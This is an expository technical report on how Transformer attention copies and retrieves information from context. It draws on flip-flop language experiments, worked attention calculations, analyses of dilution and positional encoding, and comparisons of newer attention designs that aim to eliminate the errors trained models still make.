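# How Transformers copy and retrieve from context, and why their remaining errors are hard to diagnose

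## Memory queries and the attention that answers them

A Transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Nearly all large language models are Transformers, and they write text by predicting one symbol after another. Some predictions depend on what the model learned in training. For others, the answer is already in the input, as when a model quotes a clause from a contract or reuses the current value of a variable in a program. In this report, a memory query is a point in the sequence where something stated earlier determines the correct next symbol.

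`w 0 i 1 w 1 i 0 r ?`

In this string, `w` means "store the next bit in a one-bit memory," `i` means "ignore the next bit as noise," and `r` means "report the bit now in memory." The first write stored 0 and the second replaced it with 1, so the answer is 1. The 0 just before the `r` doesn't affect the answer, so a crude rule like "repeat the last bit" fails here. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, trained Transformers on strings like this one and found that they could answer nearly every read correctly and still miss a few. These misses are awkward because researchers designed attention, the Transformer's central component, for this kind of retrieval.

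### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which a preliminary program produces by cutting up the text. A token can be a word, part of a word, a digit, or (as in the string above) a single character. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then converts the final vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the tokens 1 and 0 have logits of 3 and 1, then 1 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as 0.

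Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each part as adding its output to a running vector at that position, the residual stream, rather than overwriting it. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's first vector and everything earlier layers have added, so researchers can ask how much a single component contributed to it.

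In some papers, "residual errors" means the wrong answers that a trained model still gives on a task it almost always gets right. The term "remaining errors" is safer because it avoids confusion with the residual stream, which is unrelated.

### What one attention head computes

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. A head takes the residual stream x_i at its own position i and computes a query, q_i = W_Q x_i. From the stream at each position j it computes a key, k_j = W_K x_j, and a value, v_j = W_V x_j. Training sets the matrices W, and they stay fixed afterwards. The better a key fits the query, the more of that position's value the head brings back. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, gives the standard formula for a whole sequence at once:

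Attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d is the number of dimensions in the head, often 64 or 128. For a single position i the formula comes apart into steps:

- score: s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d
- weight: a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)
- output: o_i = W_O Σ_j a_ij v_j

A last matrix, W_O, maps the result back into the residual stream. In a language model, the sums run only over position i and earlier positions. A causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Without the mask, the model could copy the token it is being trained to predict.

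In a small example, the context has three positions, "write 0", "write 1" and "read", and each instruction and its bit form one token. (If they were separate tokens, an earlier layer would first have to attach the bit to its instruction.) The head has four dimensions, so √d = 2, but it uses only two of them. The first coordinate of a key is 1 for a write and 0 otherwise, and the second is the position number. The query at the read is (10, 4). The value is −1 for a written 0, +1 for a written 1 and 0 for the read itself.

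| Position | Token | Key | Query · key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | write 0 | (1, 1) | 14 | 7 | 0.114 | −1 |
| 2 | write 1 | (1, 2) | 18 | 9 | 0.844 | +1 |
| 3 | read | (0, 3) | 12 | 6 | 0.042 | 0 |

The weighted sum of the values is −0.114 + 0.844 + 0 = 0.730. If W_O and the final conversion to logits turn this into +0.73 for the token 1 and −0.73 for the token 0, the model gives the correct answer, 1, a probability of about 81%. The top token is correct, but 11% of the attention weight is on a bit that the second write made obsolete.

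Elhage and colleagues divide this computation into two circuits. Apart from the factor √d, which they leave out, the score equals x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j. W_Q and W_K therefore affect where the head attends only through the product W_Qᵀ W_K, and they call the path through this product the QK circuit. The OV circuit runs through the product W_O W_V and determines what the head copies from a position it attends to. In the table, the keys, scores and weights belong to the QK circuit, and the values belong to the OV circuit. A lookup can fail in either circuit. The head may attend to the obsolete write and copy it faithfully, or attend to the correct write and retrieve a garbled bit.

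The two circuits are separate enough that one can record a head's attention weights in one run, hold them fixed in another, and study the copying alone. The separation also limits what a head can do. In small models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from "in" or "at" back to an earlier "keep", which helps to predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But the OV circuit processes "keep" without any information about which word attended to it, so a head that makes both phrases more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This limit doesn't hinder copying, because the output depends only on the token being copied. In a one-layer model with twelve heads, an eigenvalue test suggested that ten had OV circuits that tended to raise the logits of the tokens the head attended to. Elhage and colleagues treat the test as strong evidence of copying, but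 not proof.

### Order, and how sharply a head attends

The head in the table could prefer the later write only because its key included the position number. Without that number, the two writes would have had equal scores. Attention by itself ignores order. Li shows that shuffling the inputs of an unmasked attention layer only shuffles its outputs in the same way. Most models therefore add a positional encoding.

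RoPE (rotary position embedding) rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so position affects their dot product only through the distance between them. ALiBi (attention with linear biases) lowers each attention score by an amount proportional to that distance. Without positional encoding (NoPE), order enters only through the causal mask. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that a first layer can recover each token's absolute position from the mask alone.

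ALiBi's penalty seems well suited to finding the latest write, since the nearest of several equally good keys wins. RoPE doesn't guarantee this, because its terms are sines and cosines of the distance, which rise and fall. Li warns against assuming that a RoPE score must shrink as a token gets farther away. Even so, most leading language models use RoPE, according to Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*. Some recent designs drop it from the layers that can attend to the whole input, including Kimi K3, which Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) cite in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*.

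Practical Transformers use soft attention, which sets the weights with softmax. Every position a head can see gets a weight above 0, and no position gets a weight of exactly 1 unless it is the only one the head can see. Many proofs instead assume hard attention, which has two common forms. Unique-hard attention puts all the weight on one top-scoring position, and *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) defines this as the leftmost one when there is a tie. Average-hard attention divides the weight equally among the tied positions. If both writes in the example had the same score, the leftmost rule would return the older bit, and averaging would return zero, which is halfway between the two possible answers.

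Soft attention can come close to hard attention if the scores are far enough apart. Tripling the query in the example turns the scores 7, 9 and 6 into 21, 27 and 18, which raises the weight on the latest write from 0.844 to 0.997 and the output from 0.730 to 0.995. How much scaling a head needs depends on the smallest gap between the top score and the others. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) states this dependence precisely and proves it.

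### Three lookup tasks

The string at the start is a sample from what Liu and colleagues call a flip-flop language, after the electronic circuit that stores one bit. They write FFL(T, p) for a probability distribution over strings of T symbols in which instructions alternate with bits. T is even and at least 4. The first instruction is always `w` and the last is always `r`. Each instruction in between is independently write, read or ignore, with probabilities p = (p_w, p_r, p_i). The bits after `w` and `i` are fair coin flips, and the bit after `r` must equal the bit after the latest `w`. In their main setting, T is 512 and p is (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Such a string has 256 pairs, about 26 of them reads, and the write that determines a read's bit is roughly ten pairs back on average. No model can predict a coin flip, so the "clean" version of the task scores only the bits after `r`.

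A flip-flop stores only one bit, but a classical theorem about automata implies that a fixed number of layers of flip-flops, running in parallel, can simulate a large class of finite-state machines. A model that handles flip-flops reliably therefore has a building block for simulating those machines.

In the copy task, the model has to reproduce a whole string, and each token it outputs is a separate memory query. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) defines the input as a start marker, tokens x_1 to x_L and a copy marker, after which the model must output x_1 to x_L. A copy with even one wrong token counts as an error. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also requires an end marker after the copy, so the model has to stop at the right place.

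In a flip-flop string, recency determines which token to retrieve. In copying, the model can use either matching text or position, and the two can give different answers. To match text, it finds where the last few output tokens occur in the source and takes the token that followed, as an induction head does. To use position, it fetches token k + 1 after writing k tokens. Suppose the source is `b a n a n a` and the model has written `b a n a`. Position gives the fifth token, `n`. Matching on the last three tokens, `a n a`, finds two places in the source, one followed by `n` and the other by the end of the string, so the model has to match all four tokens to identify the right place.

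Looking up a stated fact is the case closest to everyday use. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) give the model an input that assigns objects to boxes, then ask which box holds, say, the hat. Jelassi and colleagues put a phone book in the input and ask for one person's number. In both tasks, the model has to pick the right entry by its meaning, regardless of where it is in the list or what words surround it.

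These rules define the correct answer, but a trained model may follow a different rule that usually agrees with them. Enouen and Galhotra find that models locate the hat partly by its place in the list. To find out what a model relies on, researchers intervene in it. In an ablation, they remove a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average, and see what changes. In activation patching, they replace an internal value in one run with its value from a run on another input, and see whether the output changes accordingly.

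### Why 99.99% can be too low

Liu and colleagues use the term "attention glitch" for a trained attention network's failure to carry out an exact lookup every time. They count any accuracy below 100% as a failure, which is stricter than most benchmarks. They do so because lookups are usually part of a longer computation, which may contain a great many of them, and one wrong bit can spoil everything that depends on it.

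Suppose a model gets one lookup in 10,000 wrong, and a task such as copying a 1,000-token file needs all of its 1,000 lookups to be correct. If the errors are independent, the chance of a clean run is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.905, so the task fails about 9.5% of the time. With 10,000 lookups, it would fail about 63% of the time. Real errors may well not be independent. If they cluster on a few difficult inputs, fewer runs fail at the same average error rate. However the errors are distributed, at most 10% of 1,000-lookup runs can fail, because each run contains an average of 0.1 errors.

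## An exact lookup in two layers, and what can spoil it

A Transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer can answer every read in a flip-flop string correctly. Liu and colleagues prove this by writing out the weights (Proposition 2). The architecture can therefore express the task, so the errors of trained models must have another cause. But the lookup depends on a small difference between attention scores, which shrinks as the string gets longer, and it works only if position enters the scores in a specific way.

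### How the construction works

Each token starts as a vector with seven coordinates. Four of them record whether the token is a write, one of the other two instructions, a 0 or a 1. Of the other three, one is always 1, one holds the position j divided by the string's length T, and one is empty.

Layer 1 fills the empty coordinate with a flag that marks each `w` and the bit after it. Instructions and bits are separate tokens, so without the flag a bit after `w` would look the same as a bit after `i`. The token at position j gets a layer-1 score of j, plus 1.5 if it is a `w`, all multiplied by a common factor.

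In `w 0 i 1 w 1 i 0 r`, T is 10 because the answer will be the tenth token. Position 6 holds the bit of the second write. Its own score is 6, but the `w` just before it scores 5 + 1.5 = 6.5, so the head attends to the `w` and sets the flag. At position 7, the same `w` still scores 6.5, but position 7 itself scores 7, so the head attends there and doesn't set the flag. The bonus has to be more than 1 so that a `w` outscores the token right after it, and less than 2 so that it doesn't outscore the one after that. A `w` attends to itself, so it gets a flag too.

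Han, Chai and Wang (2026) prove in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* that if a head's scores are a linear function of position alone, they can have a unique peak only at the first or last position the head can attend to, because a straight line has no peak in the middle. Such a head can single out the start of the string or its own position, but not the token just before it.

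Layer 2 scores each position by its flag plus j/T, so every flagged position outscores every unflagged one, and the latest flagged position scores highest. The table shows the scores at the read in the example, and the attention weights before and after multiplying the scores by 30.

| Position | Token | Flag | Score | Weight | Weight, scores × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w | 1 | 1.1 | 0.119 | below 0.001 |
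| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.131 | below 0.001 |
| 3 | i | 0 | 0.3 | 0.053 | below 0.001 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.059 | below 0.001 |
| 5 | w | 1 | 1.5 | 0.177 | 0.047 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.196 | 0.953 |
| 7 | i | 0 | 0.7 | 0.080 | below 0.001 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.088 | below 0.001 |
| 9 | r | 0 | 0.9 | 0.097 | below 0.001 |

The head's value is 1 for the token `1` and 0 for every other token. With the original scores, the output is 0.059 + 0.196 = 0.255, which is closer to 0 than to the correct answer, 1. With the multiplied scores, the output is 0.953, which the layer's MLP can round to exactly 1.

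### How much the scores have to grow

The top score beats the next one by only 0.1, which is 1/T. Liu and colleagues multiply the scores by a factor of order T log T to widen this gap. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of such constructions, shows where the logarithm comes from. If the top score leads every other score by at least log 8T, each of the other positions gets at most 1/(8T) of the top position's weight. Together they get at most an eighth of it, and the MLP can round off the error. Increasing the lead from 1/T to log 8T requires a factor of T log 8T, or about 4,260 when T is 512.

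That calculation assumes the worst case, in which every competitor is as close as the nearest one. The scores actually fall by another step with each position further back, and *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* uses this to remove the logarithm. If the score drops by at least γ for every position away from the best one, the error is at most 4e^(−γ) times the largest value. For γ = 3 that is about 0.2 times the largest value, small enough to remove by rounding. The last column of the table has this drop of 3 per position, which a factor of order T is enough to produce.

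Even that factor grows with T, so weights that are sharp enough for one length are too weak for a much longer one. The problem extends beyond this particular construction. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* relies on a lemma by Hahn about Transformers with soft attention, fixed parameters, bounded position vectors and operations that never magnify a small change by more than a fixed factor. In such a model, changing one input token changes the output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the input length. But in a flip-flop read, changing one written bit has to reverse the answer. Something in the model, such as the scale of the scores or the size of the position vectors, must therefore grow by a factor of about n, unless the model uses layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size and can magnify a small difference without limit.

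A model that writes text one token at a time doesn't have the final length available, so the same paper gives a version that uses only the current position i. The score is 3i² × (flag − 1/j), which keeps the scores of neighbouring positions at least 3 apart however long the text becomes.

### A dense solution that is equally correct

Liu and colleagues describe a dense alternative to attending only to the latest write, in which the head spreads its weight evenly over every write that stored the bit now in memory. In `w 1 i 0 w 0 i 1 w 1 r`, the head would divide its weight between the written 1s at positions 2 and 10 and skip the written 0. The average of two 1s is 1, so the answer is exact.

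They describe this pattern without giving weights for it. A first layer couldn't produce it, because the query at a read is the same whether memory holds 0 or 1, and so cannot favour one type of write. Another layer has to supply that information. Because the pattern may occur, weight on an old write in an attention map isn't by itself a sign of an error. Liu and colleagues saw trained models put their largest weight on a wrong token and still answer correctly, because the correct token had a larger value vector.

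### Dilution

Proposition 3 of Liu and colleagues limits how sharply a head can attend if its weights have a fixed size. Suppose that no vector entering the head is longer than 1, and let σ be the largest singular value of W_Kᵀ W_Q, the most by which this matrix can stretch a vector. Every score then lies between −σ and σ. The sharpest case has the target at σ and the other T − 1 positions at −σ, which gives the target a weight of

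e^σ / (e^σ + (T − 1) e^(−σ)) = 1 − (T − 1) / (T − 1 + e^(2σ))

No position can get more weight than this. With σ = 5, the limit is about 0.98 at T = 512 and about 0.18 at T = 100,000. The limit falls because each extra token takes a little weight, even if it has the lowest possible score.

Liu and colleagues assume that the scores are bounded. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) derive the bound from the architecture. If the inputs come from a finite set of vectors and the layers are continuous functions, the vectors each layer produces stay within a fixed size limit, however long the input is. The spread of the scores then has a fixed maximum, so the weight on every token must approach zero as the input grows. The result applies to heads that can see the whole input, but not when position numbers increase without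 limit, as they do in the example.

They also measured the spread between the highest and lowest scores in Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, on about 4,000 tokens of code. The spread averaged 5.69 across heads and reached 14.78. If we substitute these numbers for 2σ in the formula, the most attention a head can give any one token is about 7% with the average spread and over 99% with the widest. So some heads could be close to exact at that length, but most could not.

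Dilution doesn't have to change the answer, though. The OV circuit can discard the ignored tokens by giving them a value of zero, so the weight they take only shrinks the output. If the latest write holds a 1 and gets a weight of 0.18, the output is 0.18 instead of 0.98. Its sign is still right, and layer normalization can restore its size. Ignored tokens also don't change the ratio between the weights of two writes, which is e raised to the difference between their scores.

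The protection fails when there are many writes, because an obsolete write has the same form as the current one and the OV circuit can't discard it. Suppose that all obsolete writes hold the wrong bit and score g below the latest. The latest write then outweighs n obsolete ones only if g is more than log n. When writes make up 10% of the instructions, 512 tokens contain about 25 obsolete writes on average, so g has to be more than about 3.2. At 45%, there are about 114, and g has to be more than about 4.7. Liu and colleagues suggest this dilution as a possible cause of errors on strings dense with writes.

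In some tasks every item is a candidate, so the model can't discard any. Veličković and colleagues trained a model with one attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16 and report one of its features. Its accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. They then sharpened the attention by an amount that depended on how spread out the weights were, but accuracy rose only to 57.7% with 1,024 items and 14.0% with 16,384. Hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring item, isn't a safe remedy either, because on some inputs that item is the wrong one.

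When the gap between the target's score and its competitors' is fixed, the scores only need to grow with log n to prevent dilution. Chen, Lin and colleagues find the same rate in a simplified model in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025). If the scores grow more slowly, all tokens collapse toward one direction, and if they grow faster, attention stops passing information between tokens. The researchers offer this result as a justification for the attention scaling in Qwen, a family of Chinese language models, and in YaRN, a method for extending the input length of models with RoPE.

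*Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) gives a faster rate for a model that compares a fixed query with n random tokens in d dimensions. As n grows, some tokens fall closer to the query, so the best match's lead over the others shrinks. Attention switches from averaging over many tokens to selecting the nearest one at a scale of n^(2/(d−1)). Flip-flop reads with positions divided by T are harder still, because the lead is only 1/T.

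Replacing softmax can also prevent dilution. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies α-entmax, which can give a token a weight of exactly zero. With α = 1.5 and one target, all the weight goes to the target if its score is at least 2 higher than every other token's, regardless of context length. However, α-entmax doesn't change the ranking of the scores.

### Position leaking into the score

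A head needs some information about order to choose the latest write. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) show in *Unique Hard Attention* that with a fixed number of bits per number and no positional encoding, Transformers with soft attention are exactly as powerful as ones that break every tie in favour of the leftmost position. Neither kind can find the most recent write. This doesn't contradict the proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues that a first layer can recover position from the causal mask, because the number of bits needed to tell positions apart grows with the number of positions. Jerad and colleagues offer their result as an explanation of the flip-flop errors, but it can't be the whole explanation, because models with positional encodings make them too.

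Adding position numbers creates a different risk, which is the subject of Liu and colleagues' Proposition 4. They consider one head in one layer, and a simpler task in which each token is a write of 0, a write of 1 or a no-op that leaves memory unchanged. Each position vector is the position number times a fixed constant. The score that position i gives position j then has four parts:

s(i, j) = A(x_i, x_j) + B(x_i) j + D(x_j) i + β i j

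A depends only on the two tokens. B multiplies the key's position by a number that depends on the query's token, and D multiplies the query's position by a number that depends on the key's token. The last part, the position-to-position term, combines the query's position with the key's. Two strings are enough to prove the proposition that a head can be right at every length only if β is exactly zero.

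- **A write at position 1, then only no-ops up to position T.** The head at T should attend to position 1. The score of position T minus the score of position 1 is βT(T − 1), plus terms that grow no faster than T. If β is positive, the squared term eventually dominates, and the last no-op outscores the write. So β can't be positive.
- **A write at position 1, the opposite write at T − 1, and no-ops everywhere else.** The head should attend to position T − 1. Its score minus that of position 1 is βT(T − 2), again plus terms that grow no faster than T. If β is negative, the obsolete write eventually has the higher score. So β can't be negative either.

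A β too small to notice during training can still cause errors. Suppose a write gets a fixed bonus of 10, β is 0.00001, and the other terms are zero. On the first string with T = 500, the write gets about 91% of the weight. At T = 1,300 it gets about 0.001%, and nearly all the rest goes to no-ops near the end. Hard attention picks the write up to T = 1,000 and the last no-op from T = 1,001 on. Sharpening can't fix this, because multiplying every score by the same factor leaves the last no-op highest and moves even more weight to it.

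Liu and colleagues observed this kind of drift. They trained a model with one layer, one head and linear positions on strings of length 500, then tested it on a string of 834 tokens with two writes, the second followed by 800 no-ops. Attention went to the latest write early in the string, then drifted away until, by the end, it was entirely on recent no-ops. They say only that the position-to-position term may be the cause.

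Setting β to zero isn't enough. The lookup must also be correct when the second string's two writes are swapped, and adding the two conditions shows that B must be positive at a no-op, so later keys score higher. With every added token, the score of the last no-op in the first string therefore rises relative to the write's. The write's score stays higher only if it gets a bonus that grows at least as fast, and only D can provide one. The two-layer construction avoids this problem by dividing positions by T, which keeps the advantage of later positions below the value of a flag. Its queries don't use their own position, so β is zero.

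ALiBi favours recent tokens but doesn't supply the growing bonus. If a write's content is worth at most 10 points to a head and ALiBi subtracts 0.1 per token of distance, a write more than 100 tokens back scores lower than the reading position itself. A smaller penalty extends the reach but makes neighbouring writes harder to tell apart. RoPE has no term that grows without limit, because rotation doesn't change a vector's length. Its scores are therefore bounded, so dilution applies. The latest write can be at any distance, but *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) describes ordinary RoPE as behaving like a lookup a fixed number of tokens back, and notes that it may hurt performance on longer inputs.

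Some newer designs change how content and position interact. In *PaTH Attention* (2025), the positional transformation between two tokens depends on the content of the tokens in the sequence. For any n, a two-layer model of this kind can solve flip-flop strings up to length n with an error below 1/n¹⁰⁰, using a number of bits that grows only with log n. *TRA* (2025) is based on the hypothesis that meaning and position conflict in standard attention. Its attention mechanism scores some keys so low that they get practically no weight, whatever their position.

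### What training finds

A person chose the weights in all these constructions. Training has to find suitable weights from examples, and an exact rule and a nearly exact one may give almost the same results on those examples. In the numerical example above, the head with β = 0.00001 is right on that kind of string at every length up to 500, so training on those lengths gives little reason to change it. Liu and colleagues suspect that training can settle on such solutions, but they don't prove it.

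In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) checked how well seven theories of Transformers predict what trained models do. Predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy. Many of the "easy" predictions rely on constructions like the one for flip-flops, which training may not find.

Their results on chains of lookups show how large the difference can be. In the basic task, the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and returns what came next. Small Transformers learned this, and 5 of 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding also worked on inputs eight times as long as those in training. Five of the seven theories predict that chains of two or three such lookups are also easy, but models trained on one input size at a time learned two lookups only for the smallest size, 8, and never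 learned three. Altabaa and colleagues count a task as solved at 90% accuracy after adjusting for chance, so even the models they count as successful could make far more errors than flip-flop researchers accept.

On some other tasks, the failure was in learning. Small models couldn't learn to check whether a graph contains a given edge from feedback on the final answer alone, but they could when each edge had its own feedback. Positional encoding also mattered, and no single encoding worked for every task. Models with sinusoidal positions generalized to longer inputs when fetching an item by its index, and models with relative positions did so on the single lookup.

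The order in which parts of a model learn may also matter. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) analyses a one-head model that must detect whether a string contains a given symbol. Weights that solve this task almost perfectly are easy to write down, but during training the attention weights can lag behind the output layer's weights.

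## Errors that remain on a one-bit memory task

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 Transformers on flip-flop strings. Almost all of them answered every read correctly on ordinary test strings, but most made mistakes on rarer strings that follow the same rules. No change to the model or its training reliably removed all of these mistakes.

### One model, three tests

The standard model has six layers, eight heads per layer and 19 million parameters. Liu and colleagues trained it on the clean version of the task in the main setting (512 symbols, 80% ignores) for 10,000 steps of 16 new strings each. Because results varied so much from run to run, they trained this model 500 times and each variation of it at least 25 times.

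They tested every model on three sets of strings. In each set, every instruction other than an ignore is equally likely to be a write or a read.

| Test set | Ignores | Strings | Reads | Reads per string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 1,000 | 26,508 | 27 |
| Sparse | 98% | 100,000 | 353,875 | 3.5 |
| Dense | 10% | 3,000 | 345,781 | 115 |

Sparse and dense strings can occur in the training data but almost never do. A read comes more than 100 pairs after its write only if the 100 instructions before the read include no write. The chance of that is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, in training strings and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, in sparse strings. A full training run contains about 4.2 million reads, and we can expect only about 70 of them to reach back that far. Dense strings are difficult instead because many obsolete writes compete with the latest one, which is usually only a pair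 or two back.

### Irregular errors, and a small network without them

On the ordinary test, the final error rate was exactly zero except in a few runs that hadn't converged, all with two-layer models or badly chosen training settings. On the other two tests, errors were common, and runs that differed only in their random seed ended with very different error rates. Within a single run, the error rate on sparse strings jumped from one evaluation to the next, even when performance on ordinary strings looked flat.

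A random seed affects both a model's starting weights and the training strings it receives. Liu and colleagues separated the two by combining five sets of starting weights with five sequences of training data. Both made a difference, and neither was clearly more important.

The trained models answered most sparse reads correctly, including many with distant writes, and they also made errors on dense strings, where the write is close. This pattern does not fit a model that looks only at the last n symbols, which would have to guess whenever the write was further back. Liu and colleagues also plotted one standard model's errors by distance and found no single distance at which the errors clustered.

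A one-layer LSTM (long short-term memory network) with 133,000 parameters, trained for 500 steps, made no errors on the sparse and dense tests in any of 100 runs. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size state. For this task it only has to overwrite a stored bit at each write and otherwise leave it alone. Its success shows that the ordinary training strings contain enough information to learn the rule. The Transformers lacked a tendency to settle on that rule over others that fit the same data. Liu and colleagues note that recurrent networks may still fail over much longer distances than they tested.

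### What reduced the errors

Training on the rare strings helped most. Liu and colleagues trained the standard model on an equal mixture of ordinary, sparse and dense strings, and found no errors on any of the three kinds in 6 of 25 runs. (The share of ignores in the ordinary strings is given as 90% in their main text and 80% in their appendix.) Each of the other 19 runs still made at least one error, even though long and short distances were now common in training.

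More training on ordinary strings had a much smaller effect. Training for three or ten times as many steps reduced errors on sparse strings but increased them on dense ones, whether the extra steps used new strings or repeated old ones. Model size had no consistent effect across 64 combinations of depth, width and number of heads.

Several standard techniques helped on one test without solving the other. Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers in the network to zero during training so that the network can't rely too much on any of them. A dropout rate of 0.5 on the token vectors cut errors on sparse strings about a hundredfold. Positional encodings with no trainable parameters reduced errors on dense strings but had no clear benefit on sparse ones. Changing the settings of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, made no significant difference.

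Liu and colleagues also tried attention sharpening, which penalizes a head during training for spreading its weight over many positions. One version of the penalty is proportional to the entropy of the attention weights:

H = −Σ_j a_j log a_j

Entropy is zero when one position has all the weight and highest when all positions have equal weight. In the two-layer construction, multiplying the scores by 30 reduced the entropy of the second-layer head's weights at the read from about 2.1 to about 0.19. Two other versions reward the head for a large maximum weight or for a weight vector with a large Euclidean norm.

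Sharpening reduced errors about tenfold. The best models combined it with tuned dropout and positional encodings but still made some errors. Liu and colleagues had great difficulty finding any setting that reliably beat the standard model on both sparse and dense strings.

### Sharp attention can still be wrong

Sharpening attention did not remove the errors, as it should have if blurred attention caused them. To find out why, Liu and colleagues looked inside models trained on the simpler task of writes and no-ops, where the model reports the stored bit after every token. One head in one layer can solve this task by attending to the latest write.

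In a sharpened model with six layers and eight heads per layer, Liu and colleagues found a first-layer head that did exactly this on an eight-token example. The attention patterns of a model trained without sharpening were much harder to read. But even in the sharpened model, finding the right pattern in one head doesn't establish that the model's answer depends on that head, or that the other 47 never interfere. Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining errors partly to this complexity and redundancy.

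Models with only one head avoid that problem, and some of them learned the ideal pattern. Others learned to attend sharply to the wrong place. In one example, a sharpened head kept attending to an early write after a later one had replaced it. The entropy penalty can't prevent this because it measures only how concentrated the weights are. A head with 95% of its weight on an obsolete write has the same entropy as one with 95% on the latest.

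Liu and colleagues suggest that the causal mask may favour early positions. Every position can attend to the first token, but only the last position can attend to the last token. Early writes therefore take part in more training predictions, and a head can often get the right bit from an early write that happens to have stored the same bit as the latest one. Models were much more likely to get stuck relying on early writes when half of the training tokens were no-ops than when 90% were.

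Attention can also be right in one part of a string and wrong in another, as in the drift on the 834-token string. Someone who looked only at the beginning of the attention map would have concluded that the head worked.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model can put its largest attention weight on a wrong token and still answer correctly if the correct token has a larger value vector. For example, a wrong token with a weight of 0.6 and a value of length 1 contributes 0.6, while a correct token with a weight of 0.4 and a value of length 3 contributes 1.2.

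Sharp attention makes it safer to infer which tokens the answer doesn't depend on. In a model with one layer and one head, these are the tokens with practically zero weight. With more layers, this inference no longer holds, because information from a token may already have moved to another position. Liu and colleagues concluded that trained networks generally don't match the simple constructions a researcher would write, which makes the networks' errors hard to trace even when much of the attention is easy to read.

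### Attention mechanisms that track the latest write

Since 2024, several research groups have tried to fix the way attention combines content with position. They used flip-flop strings as a test, and some came much closer to perfect accuracy.

PaTH attention makes position depend on content through its score for a query at position i and a key at position j:

k_jᵀ H_{j+1} H_{j+2} … H_i q_i, where H_t = I − β_t w_t w_tᵀ

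The model computes the vector w_t and the number β_t, which lies between 0 and 2, from the input around token t. If w_t has length 1 and points in the same direction as an older write's key, setting β_t = 1 makes H_t turn that key into zero, so the older write's score becomes 0. If β_t is close to 0, H_t leaves the key almost unchanged. A model could therefore use β_t = 1 at each new write to cancel the earlier ones, and β_t near 0 at each ignore to leave the scores as they are. The latest write keeps its score because the product of H matrices applied to its key starts with the token after it.

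*PaTH Attention* compares this method with RoPE, the Forgetting Transformer and stick-breaking attention on models with one layer, two heads and 64-dimensional vectors. The Forgetting Transformer lowers the scores of older tokens by amounts that depend on the tokens in between, and stick-breaking attention's preference for recent tokens also depends on the input. The table gives the error rates.

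| Attention | Ordinary | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 6.9% | 40.3% | 0.01% |
| Stick-breaking | 9.6% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Forgetting Transformer | 8.3% | 36.3% | 0% |
| PaTH | 0% | 0.0001% | 0% |

PaTH's error rate on sparse strings is about one in a million. Its lead over the other models is partly due to how small the models are. A one-layer RoPE model that gets 6.9% of ordinary reads wrong hasn't learned the task, so most of its mistakes aren't remaining errors in the sense used here. PaTH also computes w_t with a filter that covers three neighbouring tokens. This lets a bit carry information about the `w` token before it, a step that takes a whole layer in the two-layer construction.

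Larger models give a fairer comparison. *TRA* (Threshold Relative Attention) tested nine designs with four layers and four heads. Its RoPE models answered all ordinary and dense strings correctly but only 73% of sparse ones. A string counts as correct only if every answer in it is correct.

TRA discards every key whose content score is zero or negative, then counts distance only among the remaining keys. If only writes pass this threshold, the latest write is always at distance 1, however many ignores follow it. TRA was 100% correct on all three tests in all four runs, each with a different random seed. According to *TRA*, no Transformer had fully solved the benchmark before.

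None of the other eight designs managed this. Models without positional encoding got 99.97% of sparse strings right but only 0.15% of dense ones. A dense string has about 115 reads, so if errors were independent, an error rate of only about 5.5% per read would produce that 0.15%. The Forgetting Transformer got every dense string right but 93.4% of the sparse ones.

The method from *Contextual Position Encoding* (2024) came closest to TRA on both tests, with 100% of dense strings and 95.1% of sparse ones correct. It uses learned gates to decide which tokens count towards distance. If only `w` tokens count, the last `w` is at position 1. In that paper's own flip-flop tests, the method usually worked well on ordinary strings, but some training settings made it worse on strings with more ignores.

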